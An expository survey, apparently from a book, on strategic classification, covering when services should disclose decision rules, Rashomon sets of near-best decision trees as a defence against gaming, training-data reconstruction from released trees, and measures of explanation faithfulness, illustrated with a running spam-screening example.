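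Suppose the account service secretly uses a threshold of 1 and expects people to slow down, but users still believe that the threshold is 50. The ten slow, unverified users see no reason to change, so if they all send more than one message an hour, the screener blocks them all. Blocking the two abusers among them, whom the published rule would have let in, removes two errors, but blocking the eight honest users adds eight. Errors rise from 10 to 16, so the price of opacity is six percentage points.

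Even a good estimate of the threshold can fail, because people do only as much as they think is necessary. If the secret threshold is 29 and an honest user at 45 believes it is 31, the user slows down only to 31, loses 0.28 by doing so, and still doesn't get in.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy lowers the firm's accuracy if the share of people whose decisions it changes is more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Each changed decision either corrects an error or creates one. Secrecy cannot correct more errors than the published classifier makes, so if it changes more than twice that many decisions, it must create more errors than it corrects. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the account example, secrecy changes only 10% of decisions, well below the 20% threshold, but still lowers the service's accuracy by six percentage points.

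Everyone whose decision changes would have been accepted under the published rule but is rejected under the secret one. The price of opacity can therefore be negative if most of these people are unqualified. Secrecy also looks better if the service keeps its original threshold of 50 and nobody discovers it, because the screener is then 90% accurate and no honest user has to pay. Ghalme and colleagues' results do not rule this out, but people would have to remain ignorant of a rule that is easy to learn.

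Their first experiment used artificial data with one normally distributed feature, where everyone above zero was qualified. People could raise the feature by up to 2, so a firm that allows for gaming would set its threshold at about 2. Nearly half the population lies between 0 and 2, and these people are qualified but have to move up to the threshold. When people had only a few examples to learn the rule from, their mistakes raised the firm's error rate by about 50 percentage points. With more examples, the increase fell but levelled off at about 30 points, even though people's estimates of the rule had become very accurate.

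The second experiment used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The labels came from the site's own risk scores, so accuracy measured agreement with those scores, not how well the classifier predicted repayment. When simulated applicants knew the rule, the classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier that nobody gamed, which scored 84%. Keeping the rule secret reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had few examples and by about four when each had 4,096.

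The losses fell mainly on qualified applicants who knew little about other people's outcomes. In one simulated case, the firm would have approved an applicant on her original features. But the firm had denied nearly all of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was denied.

The firm loses accuracy because it does not know what people believe about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the firm could predict people's estimates of the rule exactly, it could train against them and recover the usual learning guarantees. Publishing the rule is a much simpler way to know what people will respond to.

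### Repeated decisions

A service that updates its rule as it goes has a harder learning problem than an outsider does. Suppose ten candidate rules each accept a different profile, and a qualified applicant could adopt any of the ten. A majority vote among the rules accepts none of the profiles, since each gets only one vote, so the applicant has no reason to change and the service wrongly rejects them. Under any single candidate rule, though, the applicant would have moved to the profile it accepts and been accepted. The service therefore cannot discard any of the rules, and it can repeat the mistake forever.

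Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by having the service accept a profile even if only a small minority of the remaining rules accept it. The required share is 1/(Δ + 2), where Δ is the largest number of other profiles that any one person can adopt. If one of the N candidate rules makes no mistakes once people respond to it, the service makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. When Δ and N are both 10, that is at most 27 mistakes, and no method without randomness can guarantee fewer than nine.

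Hiding the current rule makes this learning problem worse. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that people know only past rules, as when universities publish last year's admission cutoffs. People respond to a weighted average of these rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. With γ = 0.9 and a long history, a new rule takes about seven rounds to outweigh all earlier rules combined.

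In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten in this example, or by the largest number of original profiles that can turn into the same one, depending on the circumstances. The second factor arises because people who know the rule do not change their features if they have no chance of acceptance, so the service sees their true features when it rejects them. People who have to guess the rule may change their features and still be rejected. The service then cannot tell what their original features were or which candidate rules would have judged them correctly.

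Shao and colleagues prove this for services that do not randomise, assuming that some available rule would be perfect once people responded to it. A service that already knew this rule could use it every time without announcing it and still make no mistakes, because people would learn it from past decisions. The mistakes come from hiding the rule while still changing it.

### Whether to reveal a random choice

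A service can also choose its rule at random each time. Against someone who only wants to cause errors, it should keep the choice secret until that person has acted. Ahmadi and colleagues show that when people want to be accepted, the service should instead reveal the choice before they act.

They compare two versions of the game. In both, an adversary decides who applies next and knows only the probability that the service will use each rule. In the first, applicants also know only these probabilities when they change their features. The number of mistakes can then be at least Δ/4 times that of the best single rule, even in the long run. In the second, the service picks a rule and shows it to the applicant before they respond. The average number of extra mistakes per decision, compared with the best single rule, then falls towards zero.

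The service benefits from hiding its choice from the adversary, who would otherwise select the applicant most likely to cause an error. But showing applicants the rule lets the service predict what they will do, and it keeps them from wasting effort on changes that cannot help them.

The improved algorithm also accepts everyone at randomly chosen moments. Nobody has a reason to change their features then, so the service sees their real features and can work out how each candidate rule would have performed. With a million decisions and 12,800 candidate rules, the algorithm would do this about 21,000 times, or once in every 47 decisions. That may be acceptable for a messaging service, but a lender could hardly approve one in 47 applicants regardless of risk.

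### Publishing part of the rule

A service can disclose its rules partially. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the service publishes several possible classifiers and promises to use one of them. People are cautious, so they change their features only if the change guarantees acceptance under every published classifier. For example, a company might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates would have to be ready for both, and some who are weak in one area will decide that preparing isn't worth the effort.

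The account service could announce that its threshold is between 1 and 50 while using 50. An abuser at 80 would have to slow to 1 to be certain of getting in, which costs 1.58, so the abuser stays at 80 and the screener blocks the account. A cautious honest user at 45 slows to 1 at a cost of 0.88, although the service would have accepted 45. The decisions are the same as with a published threshold of 1, except that honest users who ignore the warning still get in.

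Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the threshold of a linear classifier affects decisions in the same way as making it harder for people to change their features. Hiding the threshold can reduce gaming, but it cannot raise the best possible accuracy. Publishing several classifiers with different weights can raise it, because people must satisfy all of them at once, and several straight boundaries together can separate people whom no single straight boundary could.

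The researchers demonstrated this on artificial data designed to need more than one boundary. A fully public classifier that accounted for gaming reached 88.4% accuracy. Adding a second possible classifier raised accuracy to 94.5%, and a third raised it to 99.2%. In a test on US employment data with simulated responses, accuracy rose as the service could keep more of its weights uncertain, then levelled off at a moderate amount. The service had to plan for the uncertainty during training. When the researchers trained a classifier for full disclosure and made its weights uncertain afterwards, accuracy fell towards 50%, no better than guessing on that data.

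Partial disclosure needs limits, because a service with complete freedom could publish a rule together with its exact opposite. Nobody could satisfy both, so nobody would change their features, but people would also learn nothing from the announcement. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator who restricts how many classifiers the service may list or how much they may differ. More uncertainty does not always hurt qualified people. In another test on artificial data, the average effort they needed to guarantee acceptance first fell as the service listed more classifiers, then rose moderately.

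The approach also relies on people being cautious. An abuser at 80 who is willing to gamble could slow to 50 for 0.60 and get in. Others could learn the true threshold by watching which accounts the service allows, just as they could if it had published nothing. If the service actually uses a threshold of 1, neither gambling nor watching helps the abuser, but honest users must then slow down.

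## Many equally good models as a defence, and what they leak

Once users have learned how to get past a classifier, the service can replace it. Training a new model takes time, so Hsu and colleagues propose that the service keep many models that are about as accurate as the best one and switch to a different one after an attack. But each model that outsiders see can reveal more about the training data, which may include personal records.

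### The Rashomon set

For most datasets, many different models are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. Hsu and colleagues write it as

R(ε) = {f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε}.

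Here F is the class of models (such as all trees of depth five or less), f̂ is the best model in F, and ε is the tolerance. The objective obj(f) is the model's error rate on the training data plus a penalty for its size, so lower is better. For trees, the penalty is usually a fixed amount λ per leaf.

In the account example, suppose that the four abusive accounts with verified phones are slow senders, and that λ is 0.01. As a tree, the screener has three leaves and an error rate of 10%, so its objective is 0.13. A rate-only tree that blocks every fast account makes the same ten mistakes with two leaves, so its objective is 0.12, the lowest possible with these two features. A phone-only tree that blocks every unverified account makes 16 mistakes and has an objective of 0.18. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore includes the screener and the rate-only tree, but including the phone-only tree would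 require a tolerance of at least 0.06.

### Finding every good tree

Ten yes/no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less, far too many to check one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method that lists the complete Rashomon set for sparse trees. Its tolerance is a proportion, so a tree qualifies if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times the best tree's. In the account example, a tolerance of 10% gives a limit of 0.132.

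TreeFARMS works as follows:

1. It finds the best tree with an existing optimiser and calculates the limit.
2. It builds trees from the root. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest objective that any completed version could have.
3. If that figure is above the limit, it discards the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
4. It stores the trees that remain, grouping subtrees that handle the same examples and have the same objective.

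For example, an unfinished tree that blocks every unverified account already has 12 mistakes and two leaves. Its objective will be at least 0.14 however it treats verified accounts, so TreeFARMS can discard it. The method also counts mistakes that no tree can avoid because examples with different labels have identical features. The 62 verified accounts are all slow, so any tree must misclassify at least four of them, which raises the minimum to 0.18.

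Grouping saves a lot of memory because there are only about as many possible error rates as training examples, while the number of trees can be much larger. On the COMPAS rearrest data, one setting with a 15% tolerance produced about 10¹² trees.

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory when there are many features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes SORTD, which is up to 100 times faster. It produces trees in order, best first, so a user can stop it early and still have the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, which does not guarantee finding every tree. It uses a quick approximate method to estimate how good a tree could be after each split, and drops the split if the estimate is worse than the limit.

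PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average where Heile and colleagues could compare it with exact results. On a dataset with 472 yes/no features, it took 35 seconds, compared with about 34 hours for SORTD. It also processed 11 million rows of particle-physics data in 40 minutes, and no other method finished this task within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to other readable models. They compute Rashomon sets for models between a rule list and a tree, which place their highest-risk leaves near the root.

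### Switching models after an attack

Hsu and colleagues use the term reactive robustness for the protection a service gets by switching to another near-best model after an attack. The service has to notice the attack but does not need to know how it works. Switching helps only if the new model disagrees with the old one on the altered inputs.

Let L(f) be the error rate of a model f on the altered inputs, judged by their original labels, and let H(f, f̂) be the share of those inputs on which f and the attacked model f̂ disagree. On any one input, f can be wrong only if f̂ is also wrong or the two models disagree. Averaging over the inputs gives

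L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + H(f, f̂).

The same argument works with the two models exchanged, so

|L(f) − L(f̂)| ≤ H(f, f̂).

If an attack raises the first model's error rate to 70%, a replacement that disagrees with it on 5% of the altered inputs is still wrong on at least 65% of them.

The next table shows the accuracy of the three account rules when the 24 abusers whom the screener blocks change their behaviour.

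| Rule | No changes | Abusers verify a phone | Abusers slow down | Abusers do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 90% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Block fast accounts | 90% | 90% | 66% | 66% |
| Block unverified accounts | 84% | 60% | 84% | 60% |

If the abusers verify phones and keep sending at the same rate, switching from the screener to the rate-only rule restores all the lost accuracy. The two rules disagree on all 24 altered accounts but agree on all 100 unaltered ones, so the service could not have predicted the benefit by comparing their decisions on its original data.

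If the abusers slow down instead, the rate-only rule is no better than the screener, and the service needs the phone-only rule. That rule disagrees with the screener on 34 accounts but raises accuracy by only 18 points, because it blocks 26 abusers and eight honest users whom the screener allowed. A rule must therefore disagree with the screener to improve on its accuracy, but the gain can be smaller than the amount of disagreement.

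### The same idea for linear models

For linear models, Hsu and colleagues measure diversity by the angle between the models' weight vectors. Suppose each model has a weight vector w of length 1 and classifies x by the sign of w·x, and the correct label y is 1 or −1. The model's margin on x is y(w·x), which is positive when the model classifies x correctly.

The most damaging attack of strength η on a model ŵ moves x straight towards that model's boundary, to x′ = x − ηyŵ. Since y² = 1, the margin of any model w on the altered input is

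y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − η cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and ŵ.

Suppose an attack has strength 0.5 and the input has a margin of 0.4. For the attacked model, θ is zero, so the margin falls to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the model misclassifies the input. A model at 60° to it with the same initial margin loses only 0.25, because cos 60° is 0.5. It keeps a margin of 0.15 and still classifies the input correctly. A model at 90° would lose none of its margin.

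Changing only the threshold of a linear model leaves the angle at zero. Hsu and colleagues warn that a Rashomon set whose models differ only in this way probably offers no protection.

An adversary who knows both models can do better by aiming between them. If the models are 60 degrees apart, the halfway direction is 30 degrees from each, and an attack of strength 0.5 in that direction lowers both margins by about 0.43, enough to make both models wrong. If the models were at right angles, the best joint attack of the same strength would lower each margin by only about 0.35, and both would still be right. Near-best models that far apart may not exist, since they would have to give the same answers using largely different information.

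### Experiments with trees

Hsu and colleagues tested switching on six datasets, which cover income, bank marketing, rearrest, credit default, diabetes and loan repayment. For each dataset, TreeFARMS produced between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees of depth five or less. The team attacked only the best tree, using an exact search for altered inputs that it would misclassify. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 in any feature, presumably before converting the features to yes/no form, since a change of 0.1 cannot flip a yes/no feature. They then measured the accuracy of every other tree on the altered inputs.

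Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on the original data generally did better under attack. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. The correlation was weaker on the income and bank marketing data, where some trees that matched the best tree on every original input still resisted the attack. The rate-only rule resists the phone attack in the same way.

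Switching to another model may recover only part of the accuracy lost to an attack. Hsu and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers that first identify named concepts and then use them to choose a class. An attack on one classifier reduced its accuracy from 97% to 44%. The other nine averaged 62% on the same altered images.

A service could let several models vote instead of switching between them. Hsu and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of models if the models fail independently and each is fooled less than half the time. If an attack fools each of 101 such models 30% of the time, the bound on that chance is about 0.015%. If their failures can have a correlation of 0.1, the corresponding bound stays above 34% however many models vote. The three account rules are far from independent, since two of them allow the account if an abuser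 makes either change alone.

### When the adversary learns the rotation

An adaptive adversary will change its attack when the service replaces its model. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this point against an earlier defence that chose one of three to six neural networks at random for each input. If attackers know all the networks, the defence relies only on hiding which one is in use, and they may find an input that fools them all.

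*Ares* (2022) found that attacks on neural networks still transferred when the defender switched between models. Even an attack that failed against one network gave the attacker useful information for fooling the others. The networks responded to input changes in similar ways, so a set of models chosen for their differences might be harder to attack.

Hsu and colleagues tested a joint attack on decision trees. They sampled 100 rows from each dataset and chose up to ten trees, each as different as possible from those already chosen. After adding each tree, they searched for altered inputs that would fool all the chosen trees at once. This attack did more damage across the chosen trees than an attack on the best tree alone, but less damage to the best tree. The attack weakened as they added trees, with accuracy rising for the best, average and worst tree in the group.

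This is fairly good evidence that finding one input to fool ten varied trees is difficult. But requiring the attack to fool every tree makes the task harder than the one a real adversary faces. If the defender rotates among the trees at random, an input that fools seven of the ten will usually get through. A spammer with many accounts can accept an even lower success rate.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that attacking many trees takes too much computation. Their search tried every combination of the trees' decision regions, so they stopped at ten trees. A faster search may exist, so the slowness of theirs is weak evidence of security.

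More importantly, the test leaves out an adversary who designs a new attack after every switch. When Hsu and colleagues attacked small trees separately, changing one feature ruined nearly all of them, and outsiders can learn small models from relatively few decisions. Switching therefore protects the service only until the adversary learns the new model. In the account example, an abuser who has paid for a verified phone can respond to the rate-only rule by slowing down. The account then passes all three rules, so switching between them no longer helps.

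Switching is still worthwhile if each new attack takes the adversary more time or money than switching takes the service. Hsu and colleagues do not measure this, and they say that no single measure of diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

### Whether the set stays useful as data change

A stored set of models is useful only if its members remain among the best when the data change. Hsu and colleagues prove that if two datasets of n rows differ in at most K rows, every model in one dataset's Rashomon set with tolerance ε is also in the other's with tolerance ε + 2K/n. Changing K rows shifts any model's error rate by at most K/n. A model's error can therefore rise by at most K/n while the lowest achievable error falls by at most K/n, so the gap between them grows by at most 2K/n.

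They tested this on four datasets with a tolerance of 0.03. They removed rows from one cluster of similar examples, duplicated rows from another, and flipped about half of the duplicates' labels. After they changed 6% of the data, more than 80% of the original models remained in the set. For a change of that size, the theorem needs a tolerance of 0.15, five times the original, to guarantee that every model remains. The main text links the 80% figure to this wider tolerance, but the appendix reports that every model remained in that case. The 80% figure therefore seems to describe the original tolerance, which makes it the more informative result.

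The models in a stable set can still all lose accuracy together. The guarantee is also weak against a large attack. If 24 of 100 accounts change, the extra tolerance is 0.48, which is large enough to include a rule that allows everyone.

Stability helps auditors, who can repeat the analysis on slightly different data and find mostly the same models. It probably also helps adversaries, because someone with similar data could run the same software and study the likely replacement models before the service used them. PRAXIS took only about a tenth of a second on the COMPAS data.

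### How much one tree reveals

A single small tree can carry little information about its training data because there are few possible small trees. Hsu and colleagues show that the number of trees with l leaves and d yes/no features is at most

C(l − 1) × (2d)^(l − 1) × 2^l,

where the Catalan number C(l − 1) counts the possible shapes. For three leaves and 20 features, this gives 25,600 trees. Learning which of them the service chose provides at most about 15 bits of information, while a table of 100 people with 20 yes/no features can hold 2,000 bits. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves.

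This calculation covers only a tree's tests and predictions. Software often also stores how many training examples of each class reached each leaf, and those counts can reveal much more.

### Reconstructing the training data

*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes DRAFT, an attack that reconstructs a random forest's training data from information readily available in common software. It uses a solver to look for a dataset that fits every tree in the forest. DRAFT could recover the data completely when every tree had been trained on the full dataset and only the features were randomised, and could still recover most of it when each tree had been trained on a random resample.

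*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) gives the constraints for a related attack on forests whose counts contain deliberate noise. The counts in each tree must add up to the number of training examples, each example must have one class, and the examples assigned to a leaf must match its counts. Earlier attacks assumed that the adversary knew the number of examples, but this one can work without that knowledge.

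The account data show how trees that look harmless separately can together reveal individual rows. Suppose an outsider sees the class counts for each leaf and wants to reconstruct the table of how many honest and abusive accounts have each combination of phone status and message rate. The phone-only tree shows 58 honest and 4 abusive verified accounts, and 12 honest and 26 abusive unverified ones. More than 100,000 tables fit those counts. Adding the counts from the rate-only tree leaves 25, and adding the screener's counts leaves one. The outsider has then reconstructed every row, though without names. With more features, a row might be distinctive enough to identify someone.

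Hsu and colleagues ran the DRAFT reconstruction attack on trees from Rashomon sets. They trained on 100 rows from each of the six datasets, gave the attack up to 200 trees, and repeated this five times. Reconstruction error was lower with trees that disagreed with one another than with trees close to the best one. It was lower still with trees picked at even intervals from the set, ranked by distance from the best.

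Hsu and colleagues found that the smallest tree revealed less than the largest, but releasing many of the smallest trees revealed more than releasing equally many of the largest. They suggest that the small trees may have been more varied in structure.

### Reconstruction and membership inference

In membership inference, an outsider tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An accurate reconstruction can reveal this, but an outsider can also learn a lot about a population without learning who was in the sample. For example, averaging the predictions of many near-best models can give a good estimate of how often people with certain features default on loans, even if the outsider cannot tell whether a particular borrower was included.

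Hsu and colleagues argue that Rashomon sets limit membership inference on large datasets because replacing one record hardly changes the set. The extra tolerance for one replaced record is only 0.00004 with 50,000 rows, but it is 0.02 with the 100 rows in the reconstruction experiment, as large as the whole tolerance they used there. The argument therefore gives little reassurance about small datasets, and the successful reconstructions do not show how much the same attack would recover from large ones. Even for large datasets, the argument is not a formal privacy guarantee.

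### The trade-off between robustness and privacy

To compare the benefits and risks, Hsu and colleagues released groups of different sizes, with the trees spaced evenly through each Rashomon set. They attacked the best tree by flipping one feature per row and recorded the highest accuracy of any tree in the group on the altered data. They also ran DRAFT on the whole group. Larger groups generally contained a tree that resisted the attack better, but they also allowed more accurate reconstruction.

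The robustness figures assume that the service can identify the best replacement after seeing the attack. In practice, it might need several attempts, and each model it tries could reveal more about the data.

Hsu and colleagues suggest a rule for deciding how many models to release. The service stops releasing them before reconstruction error falls more than 35% below a baseline, or earlier if extra models add little robustness. They describe the 35% as illustrative.

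| Dataset | Privacy limit | Where robustness gains level off | Models to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Loan repayment (FICO) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 2 | 7 | 2 |

They recommend keeping a varied set of models internally and limiting how many outsiders can see. That works best if the service seldom has to switch. A service that publishes its rules so that people can check and contest decisions discloses another model each time it switches. It can reduce the risk by leaving out the leaf counts, which would give a DRAFT-style attack much less information. If it published the counts, the COMPAS limit of two models would allow only one switch.

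## What makes an explanation faithful

A service that hides part of its rule, or switches between rules, may still have to tell users why it blocked them. The reason helps users check or contest the decision only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the classifier did. Even for a two-rule list, it can be hard to tell whether a reason is faithful.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. Suppose the account service tells a blocked user that many recipients reported their messages as spam. This explanation is plausible but false, because the screener never looks at reports. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to keep faithfulness separate from other qualities, such as plausibility. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, because an all-or-nothing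 standard may be impossible to meet in practice.

People cannot reliably spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) points out that a strange explanation may come from a flawed model or from a faulty explanation method, and a person cannot confidently tell which. If a heatmap for a photo of a dog highlights the grass, the classifier may be relying on the grass, or the heatmap may be wrong.

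*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, contains seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct label. It measures how well a model's chosen passages match the human ones separately from how faithful they are, because a model could choose the same passage as a person and still have based its answer on something else.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on five datasets and explained their predictions with a post-hoc method that estimates each feature's contribution. They counted an explanation as good if it was plausible and in neither the least faithful tenth nor the least stable tenth. On data about sleep and waking, confidence ranked a good explanation above a bad one only 24% of the time, compared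 with 50% for guessing. A filter trained on quality labels did so 77% of the time. The plausibility labels came from simulated judgments, so these results don't show how real users would have rated the explanations.

### When a readable model's own reason misleads

With a readable model, people can avoid the problem by reading the model itself, but only if they see all of it, understand its features correctly and know that the service actually uses it.

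If an unverified account sends 80 messages an hour, rule 2 blocks it. The text of rule 2 mentions only the message rate.

| Phone | Messages an hour | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 80 | block |
| Unverified | 50 | allow |
| Verified | 80 | allow |
| Verified | 50 | allow |

The decision requires both features, so changing either one reverses it. A notice that quotes rule 2 exactly, "more than 50 messages an hour", omits the condition that the phone is unverified. The user can still act on the notice by slowing down, but may wrongly conclude that the service blocks everyone who sends 80 messages an hour.

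This omission can get worse as a list gets longer. The tenth rule applies only if the nine before it did not, so quoting the tenth alone may leave out most of the reason. A decision tree avoids the problem if the notice gives the whole path to the leaf, which includes every test that led there.

Feature names can mislead too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness (what a variable does in the model) from semantic faithfulness (whether its description is accurate). In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. An explanation may correctly predict how changing that variable affects the output, but the label omits part of what the variable represents.

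The screener has the same weakness if the service calculates "messages an hour" as a daily average. An account that sent 1,000 messages in one hour and none for the rest of the day would then have a recorded rate of about 42. Someone who understood the rule would still expect the screener to block that account.

Finally, the published model may not be the one in use. A service might lower its threshold from 50 to 29 and forget to update the public list. It might also make decisions with a large unreadable model and publish a short list that imitates it, in which case the list is a post-hoc explanation, however readable it is. Outsiders can check the list against the service's real decisions if the service treats their test accounts like any others.

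### How well an imitation matches the model

A readable model that imitates another model is called a surrogate. If f is the model in use and g is the surrogate, the surrogate's fidelity on n inputs is

(1/n) Σ [g(x) = f(x)],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two models give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Fidelity compares g with the other model's answers and not with the true labels, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to an inaccurate model.

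Suppose the service uses the screener but publishes the rule "block fast accounts". All 28 fast accounts in the data are unverified, so the two rules agree on all 100 accounts and fidelity is 100%. But the published rule wrongly implies that phone verification is irrelevant. If the 24 blocked abusers verify their phones and keep sending at the same rate, the screener will allow accounts that the published rule would block, and fidelity will drop to 76%.

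Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a similar problem inside a translation model. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word might respond to the profession or to the gender. Only a response to the profession would show that the model assumes doctors are men, but the training data fit both readings equally well. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable and hold up on different kinds of data. One verified account at 80 messages an hour would be enough to tell the two account rules apart.

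### Scoring the reason for one decision

Researchers usually test an explanation of a single decision by changing the input and observing how the model's score changes. Let s(x) be the score for that decision on input x. For the blocked account, s is 1 if the screener blocks the account and 0 if it allows it. Let R be the set of features the explanation names.

*ERASER* introduced two measures for this purpose:

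comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the named features weakens the decision. A low sufficiency score is also good, because it means that those features support the decision by themselves.

An evaluator can delete words from a text, but an account always has some phone status and message rate, so "removing" a feature means replacing it with a baseline value. If the baseline is a verified phone and a low message rate, the possible reasons for blocking the account at 80 messages have the following scores.

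| Reason | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 messages an hour | 1 (good) | 1 (bad) |
| Phone is unverified | 1 (good) | 1 (bad) |
| Both | 1 (good) | 0 (good) |

Comprehensiveness gives the incomplete reasons full marks, and only sufficiency detects that something is missing.

Many explanations give each feature j a number φⱼ, called an attribution, instead of just listing the important features. Faithfulness correlation tests whether larger attributions go with larger effects. The evaluator draws random sets S of a fixed number of features and calculates

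corr(s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φⱼ),

where the sum covers the features in S. A correlation of 1 is the best result.

Suppose the service also records each account's language, which the screener does not use. Resetting one feature at a time lowers the score by 1 for the phone, 1 for the message rate and 0 for the language. Attributions of 1, 1 and 0 have a correlation of 1 with these changes. Attributions of 0, 1 and 0, which credit only the message rate, have a correlation of 0.5. Attributions of 10, 10 and 0 also have a correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale.

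Another measure, infidelity, does take scale into account. For yes/no features, it is the average of

(Σ φⱼ − [s(x) − s(x without S)])²,

so lower values are better. For the screener, it is impossible to get every change right. Resetting the phone alone lowers the score by 1, resetting the rate alone lowers it by 1, and resetting both also lowers it by 1. The two attributions would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1. If the three changes are equally likely, the best compromise is two-thirds for each feature, and infidelity is still 1/9.

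### How the baseline changes the verdict

A reason can pass or fail depending on the baseline. To test whether "more than 50 messages an hour" is sufficient, the evaluator keeps the rate at 80 and resets the phone feature to a baseline. The next table shows four ways to do this.

| Phone reset to | Average score | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0 | 1 (fails) |
| Unverified | 1 | 0 (passes) |
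| Status of a random account | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Status of a random fast account | 1 | 0 (passes) |

Resetting the phone to "unverified" changes nothing, so the test cannot detect that the reason depends on it. The last row is more worrying because its method sounds reasonable. An evaluator who wants realistic inputs might take the missing value from accounts with a similar message rate, but all the fast accounts are unverified, so the incomplete reason gets a perfect score.

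If the 24 blocked abusers verified their phones, only four of the 28 fast accounts would be unverified. Sufficiency on the same test would rise sharply, to about 0.86, even though neither the screener nor the reason had changed.

Comprehensiveness also depends on the baseline. Resetting the message rate from 80 to 20 lifts the block, but resetting it to 60 does not, so a baseline of 60 would make the message rate look irrelevant.

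### Why the criteria disagree

Different criteria can rank the same explanations differently even when they share a baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a model that has four yes/no features. The input has all four features and a score of 20, and removing a feature means setting it to "absent". The table compares three explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-ranked features, and infidelity uses the effect of removing one feature at a time.

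| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion. Explanation A gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature alone, but its top two features are a poor summary because the model's score is only 1 when no others are present. Explanation C lists features 3 and 4, which seem unimportant individually because removing feature 3 lowers the score by two points and removing feature 4 lowers it by one. Removing both lowers it by 19 points, because the model can largely make up for the loss of either one by using the other.

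The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Similar disagreements can arise whenever features interact, as they do in most rule lists and trees.

Shanklin and colleagues express eight published criteria in a common form. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which changes in the score count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the criteria disagree mainly because they test different claims, rather than because of measurement error. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but it does not specify what the explanation is supposed to mean.

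The explanation "More than 50 messages an hour" could mean that the block depended on the message rate, which is true and can be tested with comprehensiveness. It could also mean that this rate always leads to a block, which is false and can be tested with sufficiency, using a verified baseline. The two scores no longer conflict once the service states which meaning it intends.

This argument is convincing for such cases, but it lets services choose whichever meaning makes their explanation pass. Shanklin and colleagues respond that evaluators must justify their choices by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Their framework also covers only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. If these tests use only the model's decisions, they cannot distinguish the screener's rule list from its equivalent risk score, which reaches the same decisions by different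 steps.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that denies credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. The official interpretation of the regulation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that these requirements still apply.

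They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time, and record how much each switch raises the predicted risk.
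4. Average each factor's effect over every possible order of switching, and report the factors with the largest averages.

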